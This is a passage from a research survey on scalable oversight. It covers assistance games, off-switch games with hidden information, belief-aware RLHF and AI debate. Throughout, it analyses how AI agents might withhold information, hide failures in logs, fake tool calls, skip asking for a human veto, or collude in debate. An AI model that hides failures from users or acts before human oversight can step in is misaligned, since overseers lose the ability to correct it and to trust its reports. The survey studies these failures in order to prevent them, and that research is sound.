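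Human error can also give the assistant a reason to withhold information. Emmons and colleagues imagine someone choosing between two options for a command. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which option is better, so the human expects that option to be worth 4. Suppose that the human chooses according to the RLHF choice formula with β = 1, and so makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With the summary, they pick the better option 98% of the time, for an average value of 3.93. With the manual, they pick it 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and almost always when it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86. The assistant therefore shows them the summary. The gain is small and depends on this particular model of human error, but for every finite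 level of reliability Emmons and colleagues can construct a game in which withholding information is best.

They also simulated a game in which a human chooses among five products. The human sees one component of each product's value, the assistant sees the other component for some of the products, and the assistant can hide products from view. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five and so making the choice itself. With a more reliable human, hiding a product also kept the human from using what they knew about it. An assistant with no private information then did best to hide nothing, and the best number to hide rose as the assistant had more.

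### What a communication channel would fix

If the assistant can tell the human which versions are compatible, it has no reason to edit the list. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant has an unlimited channel to the human, there is some optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never interferes with observations and the human takes them at face value. If the human can also send messages to the assistant, trick questions are no longer needed either. Both theorems concern optimal pairs, so their guarantees don't cover a human who makes mistakes.

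The channel must be able to carry everything the assistant has observed, take no time or effort to use, and deliver messages that the human reliably understands and can act on. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that real messages do take time and effort and that the two sides will sometimes misunderstand each other, so they expect interference to matter in practice even when an assistant can send text.

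An evaluator who doesn't have time to read a full log would gain little from a message containing all of it. A summary would help, but the assistant would choose what to leave out. The human also needs a reason to believe the message. An assistance game provides one because the assistant shares the human's reward by definition, but it is often uncertain whether a real system shares the user's goals.

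An outside observer may struggle to tell helpful from harmful interference. Emmons and colleagues suggest building systems that disclose when they have filtered what a user sees and let the user override the filter.

### Acting without asking

Partial observability can also weaken a human veto. In the original 2017 off-switch game, an assistant that is uncertain about the human's preferences always does best to let a rational and fully informed human decide whether to switch it off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives each side information that the other lacks.

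In their main example, an assistant has written code to delete some files. The code suits either the old or the new version of the human's operating system. The assistant knows which version the code suits, and the human knows which version they have. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs if the code runs:

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
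| Human has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Human has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission, the human should agree only if they have the new system. Both players then average (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs old-system code at once and asks only about new-system code, which yields (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The human can then infer from the question that the code is for the new system, but cannot stop the old-system code from running, even when it is going to fail.

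If the assistant could communicate fully, it could also solve this by telling the human which code it had written and always leaving the decision to them. The average would then rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues construct cases in which a partial improvement, either giving the human more information or letting the assistant send a limited message, makes the optimal assistant ask less often. They leave open how common such cases are outside their examples.

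An assistant that skips the question is, by definition, maximising the shared payoff. Garber and colleagues warn that this payoff may leave out part of what people want, which is the kind of error a human veto is supposed to catch.

### The cost of solving the game

Finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard in general, so no algorithm can solve every such game in time polynomial in the game's size. This is partly because each player has to reason about what the other has seen. Emmons and colleagues note that if the two share all their information, the problem falls into a class that is probably easier, though still hard. Fixing a model of the human in advance also turns it into a problem with a single decision-maker, and most practical work does this.

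Approximate solutions are possible in simpler games. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in which the human sees a preference, acts on it, and the assistant responds to the action. Even with ten possible preferences and ten actions per player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. Their algorithms run efficiently and, over many rounds, earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair would have earned. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

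These guarantees are only indirectly relevant to deception. The human in this game sees everything relevant, and the assistant learns the true reward after every round, so the assistant doesn't need to rely on anyone's judgment. The human must also follow a prescribed learning algorithm.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games that are much easier to solve. When several actions serve the task equally well, the human chooses one that reveals the goal, and the assistant interprets the action knowing it was chosen for that reason. This settles the assistant's uncertainty in a single step. The method depends on people choosing their actions in order to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested it on a simple block-building task.

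### The cost of modelling the human

The human model and the human's values cannot both be learned from the same data without further assumptions, according to a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that Lang and colleagues cite. A person who keeps choosing the option that looks worse may be making mistakes or may want something unexpected, and you can't tell which from the choices alone.

Benavoli and colleagues raise another problem, which affects preference data in particular. People who have to choose between two options they cannot really compare may choose differently on different days, and a learner will treat this as irrationality. In the off-switch game, an assistant has less reason to defer to the human if it considers them irrational and is too sure of what they want. They prove that when human rationality is limited, the assistant will stay under supervision only if it explicitly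 represents its uncertainty about the human's preferences, rather than just producing a single best guess.

### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers solved only assistance games with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in a version of Minecraft. A human and an assistant build a house, but only the human sees the plan. Both can place and break blocks in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Each correct action earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

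An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm barely helped. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this abandons the shared reward and could be dangerous. Such an assistant might stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

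The AssistanceZero algorithm separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, then uses these predictions to compare courses of action.

Modelling the human took considerable work. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared eight models. Those that assumed near-optimal behaviour predicted people's actions poorly and completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, whereas real people completed 25%. Models that purely imitated the recordings predicted people's actions well but built too slowly. The best compromise was a model that combined imitation with planning, which Laidlaw and colleagues used to train and test the final assistant.

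| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict human builders | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The advantage also held with real people. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

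This is good evidence that a large assistance game can be solved well enough to help people. It doesn't test the claim about deception, because the human model works from the full state of the grid and the assistant can't hide any of it. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, because evaluators would have had to judge single actions, such as a step to the left, that mean little in isolation.

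### Attempts with language models

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the method might work for chatbots. The players' messages would be their actions, and a written description of a task would replace the house plan. One language model would play the human, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For a coding assistant, the goal could be a set of tests that the human cannot see. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, because it wouldn't know the task at first and the reward would depend on the whole conversation.

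Later work has adopted parts of this design. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines a conversational assistance game in which the assistant must discover a user's intent, expressed in ordinary language. The assistant plans with a fixed model of the user, which differs from the simulator that plays the user so that the test is more realistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a similar setup for training. A language model extracts users' goals from real conversations, a simulated user pursues one of them, and a judge that knows the goal scores the assistant, which sees only the conversation. Differences between simulated and real users are a known source of error in this kind of training.

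In both designs, the hidden quantity is what the user wants. But the installer's user doesn't know what the assistant did. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that an assistant would gain little by fooling the simulated user, since the judge would still give it a low score. That is true only if the judge can detect the deception. A judge that reads only the conversation cannot distinguish a successful installation from one the assistant falsely reports as successful.

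Hidden tests avoid this problem because their results depend only on the program, not on what the assistant says about it. But a developer who has such tests can also use them as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, and when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, their model misled people far less often. So the protection against deception during training comes from basing the reward on facts that the user cannot see. The assistance game adds a reason for the assistant to find out what the user wants.

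## When the evaluator's beliefs must be approximated

Belief-aware RLHF looks for values that would explain the evaluator's choices, given what the evaluator believed had happened, and then uses those values to score what actually happened. In its exact form it needs the whole belief matrix, which gives the probability the evaluator assigns to every course of events after every observation. The installer's matrix is small enough to write out by hand. But a task with 20 steps, each of which can go one of two ways, has over a million possible courses of events. No evaluator holds that many probabilities in their head, so a developer couldn't obtain the matrix by asking the evaluator for it.

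Leon Lang and Patrick Forré start from this obstacle in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They describe the evaluator's beliefs in terms of features and ask how inaccurate a developer's model of those beliefs can be before training yields the wrong values.

### Beliefs about features

Someone reading the installer's log thinks something like "the drivers are in, and CUDA may have failed". A feature is a property of this kind, which a course of events can have to a greater or lesser degree. Each course of events s has a list of feature strengths, λ(s). Each observation o leaves the evaluator with a list of believed strengths, ε(o). The evaluator's values are a list of weights, w, with one weight per feature. Then

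true return of s = w₁λ₁(s) + w₂λ₂(s) + …

apparent return after seeing o = w₁ε₁(o) + w₂ε₂(o) + …

The evaluator's choices reveal apparent returns. Because both sums use the same weights, training can infer the weights from those choices and then use them to score what actually happened.

In the installer example, the features could be that the drivers are installed (weight 1), that CUDA is installed (10), that the CUDA installation failed (−5) and that the agent hid a failure (−1). If the user thinks there is a 50% chance that a quiet log hides a failure, the user's belief gives these features strengths of 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The log's value is then 1 − 2.5 − 0.5 = −2, as before, while the value of an actual hidden failure is 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. The belief matrix is the special case in which each possible course of events has its own feature.

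The saving depends on each feature adding to the total value independently of the others. If a hidden failure matters much more when the user has a deadline, the list needs another feature for that combination, and a long list of combinations brings back much of the original problem.

### What the evaluator's choices can reveal

One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns a security vulnerability that the evaluator doesn't detect. Suppose that a working program is worth 5 points to the evaluator and a vulnerability costs them 20, and that they compare three programs:

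| Program | What is true | What the evaluator believes | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works, secure | Works, secure | 5 | 5 |
| B | Works, vulnerable | Works, secure | −15 | 5 |
| C | Doesn't work, secure | Doesn't work, secure | 0 | 0 |

From the evaluator's choices, we can infer that a working program is worth 5 points more than a broken one. We can't infer the value of a vulnerability, because the evaluator would make the same choices if it were worth −20, 0 or +20. This is an ambiguity, a difference between return functions that no amount of the available feedback can reveal, and it would remain even if we had a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

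Now add program D, which also works but is so short that the evaluator notices its vulnerability and rates it 20 points below A. Training can then infer the weight of −20 and apply it to B, which drops from 5 points to −15 even though every evaluator rated it as highly as A.

With D included, the belief model is complete, meaning that any two sets of weights that give every observation the same apparent return also give every course of events the same true return. For the model to be complete, the evaluator needs to recognise vulnerabilities in only some cases, as long as they care about them equally in the others.

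The main attraction of this approach is that people could teach an AI their values on work they understand, and training could apply those values to work they don't. But something has to detect the vulnerability in B before training can penalise it, and a model of the evaluator's beliefs doesn't find flaws. Detection is easy in the installer example because the developer can record every command and error message. When the evaluator lacks skill rather than access, the full record may contain the flaw without anyone being able to identify it.

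### Getting the beliefs roughly right

Errors in the assumed beliefs can badly distort the inferred values. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that B is vulnerable. They then value B at 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 3, which is 2 points less than A. A developer who knows about the 10% recovers the correct weight of −20, but one who assumes 20% infers −10, and one who assumes 5% infers −40. All three assumptions perfectly fit the evaluator's choices between A and B. Only a case such as D, which determines the weight independently, would expose the mistake.

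Lang and Forré therefore propose a weaker requirement than exact beliefs, called covering. An assumed belief model covers the true one if, whatever the evaluator's values are, some single set of weights in the assumed model gives both the correct return for every course of events and the correct apparent return for every observation. The assumed model can use different features from the evaluator's, and many more of them.

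If the assumed model covers the true one and is also complete, training recovers the correct return function:

1. Because the model covers the truth, some set of its weights fits the evaluator's feedback and also gives the true returns.
2. Training finds a set of weights that fits the feedback, though perhaps not the same set.
3. Because the model is complete, any two sets that fit the same feedback give the same returns. The weights that training found therefore give the true returns as well.

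Like the earlier theory, this assumes there are enough comparisons to determine the apparent returns up to a constant. Under these conditions, the installer gains nothing by hiding an error, because its reward depends on what happened rather than on the log.

Adding features to the model makes it more likely to cover the truth but less likely to be complete. Suppose a cautious developer worries that people feel differently about vulnerabilities in short and long programs, and gives each kind its own feature. The larger model still covers an evaluator who dislikes both equally, since training could give both features a weight of −20. But program D now determines only the weight for short programs. Nobody noticed a vulnerability in a long program, so the weight for long programs could be anything, and the ambiguity returns.

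Covering therefore requires features broad enough that what people recognise in easy cases carries over to hard ones. A developer can't just include every conceivable feature and use the data to select the relevant ones.

### Taking the features from a foundation model

Li and colleagues object that someone has to specify the evaluator's beliefs in advance. Lang and Forré suggest that this problem might be avoided by building the belief model from the internal representations of a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data. Such a network represents whatever it is processing as long lists of numbers, which could serve as the features.

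In outline, training would run as follows:

1. Give the foundation model the full record of what the AI did, and read off its internal representation. This stands in for λ(s).
2. Obtain a representation of what the evaluator would believe after seeing only their part of the record. This stands in for ε(o).
3. Fit weights to the representations of the evaluator's beliefs so that they predict the evaluator's choices.
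4. Apply those weights to the representations of the full records, and use the results as the reward.

The method requires a linear translation between the two sets of concepts, meaning that each of the evaluator's features must be a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's representation. For instance, "this program is vulnerable" might correspond to 0.7 times one number plus 0.3 times another. Training can absorb the 0.7 and the 0.3 into the weights it learns, so nobody has to work out the translation, name the features or ask the evaluator about them.

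The same translation must also work for beliefs, which is probably the harder condition. When the evaluator overlooks a vulnerability, the representation in the second step must show the program as secure. But a capable foundation model reading the same code may detect the vulnerability. If training then treats the model's representation as the evaluator's belief, the equal marks for A and B imply that the evaluator doesn't mind vulnerabilities, and training repeats the error of standard RLHF. The model has to represent the evaluator's mistakes accurately while also representing the full record correctly.

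An AI might also represent a program's behaviour in concepts that no weighted sum can translate into the evaluator's idea of a vulnerability. Research on eliciting latent knowledge faces the same difficulty. Even a good translation can fail once an AI is trained against it. Training rewards the AI for whatever scores well in the foundation model's representation of the full record, so the AI could benefit from flaws that this representation leaves out. The incentive to fool the person would then have become an incentive to fool the foundation model, which has more information than the person but still not all of it.

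Lang and Forré call for empirical tests and, in the journal version of the paper, present their work as outlining practical research directions for implementing the approach. The mathematics shows what a foundation model would have to provide, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether one can provide it.

In 2024, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposed a less demanding approach, which adjusts the formula that links values to choices so that it accounts for evaluators' knowledge and judgment. This fits easily into existing training. But if the adjustment only reduced the influence of unreliable evaluators, it would not help with the installer, because every user sees the same quiet log and can make the same mistake.

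### Beliefs about what an agent can do

Evaluators' beliefs about how capable the agent is can also affect their choices, even when they have seen everything it did. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. In a clip of the cliff road, the car arrives safely and sooner. An evaluator who expects the trained car to drive perfectly should prefer that clip. But if the trained car will steer less precisely, rewarding the cliff road could send it over the edge.

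This belief is about what the agent will do when it tries to repeat the behaviour, or after the clip ends. The installer's user, by contrast, is unsure about what has already happened. The two beliefs can influence each other, since someone who thinks an agent rarely fails will probably suspect fewer hidden failures, but they need different corrections. The installer's user could learn what happened from a complete log, but not how well the agent will do next time.

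Dandekar and colleagues change the choice formula accordingly, replacing the sum of rewards with the sum of each action's advantage. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average choice in that situation, assuming the agent goes on to behave as the evaluator expects. The researchers define an ideal belief as one that would lead the evaluator to give whatever feedback on a fixed set of clips trains the best policy. Believing that the agent is perfect isn't always ideal, because a weak agent may do better if evaluators steer it away from risks.

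Their theorem limits the damage when the evaluator's belief differs from the ideal. If the evaluator misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy's expected return falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ),

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 point can cost up to 10 points, and with γ = 0.99 up to 100. The proof is simple. The error can change the policy in only one situation, each visit to that situation costs at most δ, and the discounted number of visits can't exceed 1 / (1 − γ).

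The theorem assumes that clips last a single step, that evaluators follow the choice formula without random error, and that the policy respects every choice and stores a separate decision for each situation. It therefore doesn't cover neural networks, in which a mistake about one situation can change behaviour in others. Dandekar and colleagues extend the bound to several errors by using the largest, but this seems to understate their combined effect when two errors affect the same decision. An evaluator who undervalues the best action by 0.6 and overvalues a worse one by 0.5 could choose the worse one even if its true value is a full point lower.

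The test used a 7 × 7 grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent sometimes moved at random. Simulated evaluators judged 100 of its journeys, assuming a rate of random moves that could be wrong. The table shows the trained agent's average return.

| Random moves the evaluator assumes | Agent makes 0% | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
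| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result for three of the four agents. The exception was the agent that made 10% of its moves at random, for which evaluators who assumed perfect play did more than twice as well as those who assumed the true rate. For the two clumsiest agents, assuming perfect play led the trained agent to walk too close to the cliffs, but the correct assumption helped only modestly. With 30% random moves, it beat the assumption of perfect play by only 0.37 points, and the margins of error overlap. An accurate estimate of an agent's clumsiness usually helps, but it isn't necessarily the best belief for an evaluator to hold.

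#### A test with people

To see whether real evaluators behave this way, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare clips from a driving simulator. Some first watched a car overtake safely and obey traffic laws. Others watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs. In each pair, the car drove legally along the same road for the same length of time, but it drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

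After attention checks and the random removal of a few participants to balance the groups, 46 people remained in each. The people who had watched the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had watched the safe car (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which the paper classes as a small effect. If one person is drawn at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to have the stronger preference for caution than the weaker one. The control group didn't differ significantly from either the crash group (p = 0.229) or the safe group (p = 0.847).

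The study also checked whether participants' beliefs had changed. Participants wrote down which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated the car's safety from these answers, giving lower ratings for the group that had seen the crash. This supports the explanation that the videos changed what people thought of the car, although seeing a crash might also make someone more cautious about driving in general.

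The filtering also calls for some caution, because the checks removed 113 of the 259 participants and the analysis counted only answers given with extremely high confidence. Dandekar and colleagues defend this as a guard against careless answers, and their statistical test is conservative. The result is good evidence that two very different introductions can lead people to different preferences, but it doesn't establish how wrong evaluators' beliefs are in ordinary RLHF, where they aren't shown a crash beforehand.

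They advise telling evaluators about the agent's known limitations and showing them examples from its current policy as training proceeds. The examples have to be representative, since a developer who leaves out the failures is manipulating the evaluators. Partial observability makes this harder, because the installer's users would learn nothing about hidden failures from a fair sample of its logs. The users would need to see the complete records, at least for the examples.

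*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) addresses another problem, in which the learning system cannot see the true state and has to infer it with an imperfect model.

### What the approximation costs

The data have to include work that evaluators understand well enough to reveal their values, and the features in that work have to match those in the work they don't understand. A larger representation requires more examples. Determining d independent weights takes at least d + 1 different observations even if evaluators never choose at random, and a foundation model's representation can contain thousands of numbers. A developer could reduce the number of examples needed by selecting a few features that seem relevant, but might leave out one that the evaluators care about.

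Someone also has to keep the full records and build the model of what evaluators believe. The driving study suggests that this model could go out of date. If a single video can shift people's preferences by changing their expectations, then months of experience with an agent, or news of an incident, might change how they interpret its logs. A belief model fitted to last year's evaluators could then be wrong about this year's, and training would treat choices that reflect new beliefs as evidence of different values.

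The assumptions about covering and linear translation are harder to check, because a wrong belief model can predict every choice correctly. A developer could test them by hiding part of the record from some evaluators, inferring their values with the belief model, and comparing the resulting scores with those of evaluators who saw everything. This would be fairly easy to do in the installer case. If nobody can find a program's flaws, there are no better-informed evaluators to compare with, so the developer would have to trust that a method that worked on easier programs still works on that one.

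## Debate between AI systems in front of a weaker judge

Debate uses a second AI to find flaws that the evaluator has missed, which a model of the evaluator's beliefs cannot do. The second AI is rewarded for persuading the evaluator, or judge, that the first AI is wrong. The judge may know much less than either debater.

### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two AI agents with a human judge.

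1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two may give the same one.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and each can reply to what the other has said.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training adjusts both agents towards statements that win.

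One model can play both sides, which keeps the opponents equally strong. Nobody assigns an agent a false answer to defend. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use the model's answer.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii, because Bali was already a good enough answer to Alaska. This rule keeps the debate short because the agents follow one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant.

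When a question involves more material than the judge can read, the agents may show the judge small parts of it. Irving and colleagues require that these parts be impossible to fake. For example, two agents can't usefully debate the result of a coin toss if the judge never sees the coin.

### Why refuting a lie might be easier than sustaining it

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to make the false statement fit everything else the judge may learn, while the opponent can choose where to attack. Irving and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a cat, hidden from the judge. The honest agent points to the cat's green eye. The liar, who says the picture shows a dog, calls the eye a blade of grass and then has to explain why there is no green just above or below it. The researchers tried this game informally with human debaters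 and found that lying was extremely difficult, but they did not run a formal experiment.

A short debate can settle a question that the judge could not work through. In one mathematical example, Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰ (about a million). The judge can check whether a single number is prime but has no time to count them all.

1. Alice states the total and the number of primes in the lower half, which also fixes her figure for the upper half.
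2. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong. Bob says which.
3. Alice splits that half in two, and Bob again picks the part she has got wrong.
4. After 20 rounds one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer only the questions in the class P. If one agent supplies a solution for H to check, the range widens to NP. In a debate about question q, Alice has a winning strategy if

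there is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃ … such that H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes,

where Alice chooses x₁, x₃ and so on, and Bob chooses the others. With a polynomial number of turns, statements of this form cover PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect debaters could therefore lead a quick judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE.

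Irving and colleagues call this an analogy because it assumes perfect play and a judge who never makes mistakes. It also gives the honest agent unrealistic computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which an honest agent can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest agent that uses exponentially many. These debates require the debaters to write out the complete argument in a form that people could check.

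### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting debate, Bob wins because he can tell which half is wrong. A dishonest agent can often arrange its argument so that its opponent can't tell which part is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) traces this objection to work by Barnes in 2020, in which such arguments arose without anyone planning them.

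Their example is a number that is the product of two very large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Both agents know that this must be false for at least one range. Bob would have to factorise the number to say which one, and widely used encryption depends on that being hard. He therefore has to guess a range, and Alice almost always wins.

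Prover-estimator debate relieves Bob of having to find the flaw.

1. The prover breaks its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks that subclaim down in the same way, and the process repeats until a human can judge what remains.

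In each round, if the prover correctly named the direction of an error, it gains points in proportion to the size of the error, and the estimator loses the same number. The game measures each error against the estimator's next set of probabilities or, in the last round, against the human's judgment.

Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither agent knows which. The estimator gives each a 0.1 probability of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is wrong by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error falls to at most 0.01, so the prover gains very little from obfuscation.

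However, an estimator can also cast doubt on every part of a sound argument. The proof that an honest prover can still win assumes that the prover knows the answer to every subclaim in its argument and that the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. For example, an argument might claim that most studies of a drug find that it works, when two thirds of them do. Overturning that majority means discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. A chain of ten steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 10.

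If no stable argument exists, the prover loses even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety, since the estimator can beat a dishonest prover without either assumption. But the guarantee is weak in practice, because an honest prover's expected score is only certain to be at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points, where d is the depth of the breakdown. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/256 of a point, while the prover can win or lose up to a whole point in the last round alone. The bound on the estimator's work also grows eightfold with each additional subclaim per round. The result is theoretical, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

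### An opponent for the installer

In the installer example, the agent that ran the commands would argue that the user should accept its work, and an opponent with access to those commands would argue against it. When the CUDA installation fails silently, the opponent quotes the command that discarded the error message. A successful installation always appears in the log, so an attempt that does not appear there must have failed. The user can resolve the dispute by checking one line of the record. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a similar debate about a program, in which a reviewer narrows the disagreement to which version of a software library is in use, and the judge checks only that.

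This works under three conditions:

- **The opponent can see the command.** If it has only the log, it knows no more than the user. The faked tool calls in the Hugging Face incident show that agents may also tamper with fuller records.
- **The opponent gains by exposing it.** Making one agent's gain the other's loss provides this. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both seem honest, but warn that they could then collude on a consistent set of lies.
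- **The judge can check the claim.** Otherwise the user hears an accusation and a denial, and the opponent could just as easily accuse an agent that had stopped after installing the drivers.

The opponent must also succeed often enough. Suppose that the user's valuation after the debate serves as the reward. With the earlier values, a visible error is worth −4, a quiet log −2, and a hidden failure that the user knows about −5. If the opponent exposes a fraction e of hidden failures, hiding them is worth

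e × (−5) + (1 − e) × (−2) = −2 − 3e

on average. This is worse than −4 only if e is greater than two thirds. If the user takes the opponent's silence as proof that nothing is hidden, a quiet log rises to 1, and the opponent has to expose more than five sixths of hidden failures. Trust in the opponent makes each failure it misses more profitable for the agent.

The installer's record is short enough that the developer could show the user all of it. An opponent is more useful when the revealing command is one line among thousands.

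### When the debaters have information the judge lacks

Debate has its best results in settings like this one, where the installer's opponent has seen something that the user has not. In Irving and colleagues' test, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When two agents argued for different digits by taking turns to reveal pixels, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time. The liar had to commit to one digit in advance, and without that rule the honest agent won only 74.4% of the time.

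Between 2022 and 2024, researchers moved on to reading comprehension, with debaters who could read a passage hidden from the judge. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, early experiments by Parrish and colleagues, with debates of one or two turns, brought no significant improvement. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had more success with skilled human debaters, though not with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues reported good results with AI debaters in 2024.

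Most of these studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), and found that many of the judges' mistakes arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF in that nobody challenges the AI. But researchers usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, and an AI left to choose its own answer might do so less often. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that this makes consultancy artificially weak.

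*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate and consultancy on 121 claims about COVID-19. The participants were 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with reference sources to cite. Participants judged whether a claim was true, went through three rounds in which they could ask questions, and then judged it again. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

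| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate finished about 10 points ahead of consultancy overall. About 7 of those points came from debate improving people's judgments, and the rest came from consultancy making them slightly worse and from a small difference at the start. The lead was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views, but 4.7 points and not statistically significant among sceptics. When an unopposed consultant argued for a falsehood to people who had started with the right answer, about half of them gave it up.

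### When nothing is hidden from the judge

In the reading experiments, debate's advantage shrank once judges could see the passage. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that the debaters had helped partly by finding evidence, rather than by making judges better at checking an answer. In 2024, a team led by Zachary Kenton found mixed results on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge sees the whole problem and lacks only the skill to solve it. Elasky and colleagues' later study, which also hid no information from the judge, found that debate helped in three of five model pairings and that a single critique provided most of the benefit.

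People may not know enough about a subject even when nobody is withholding anything. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 human participants and several AI judges. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, neither of which had privileged access to the answer, argued for the opposing statements. Each had three turns of at most 100 words.

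Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). In a separate group given consultancy, accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The p-value is for the change within the debate group and does not compare debate with consultancy. The debate group also had more room to improve because it started well below chance. Even after the debate, people chose the false statement about two times in five, so their judgments would make a noisy training signal. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not help.

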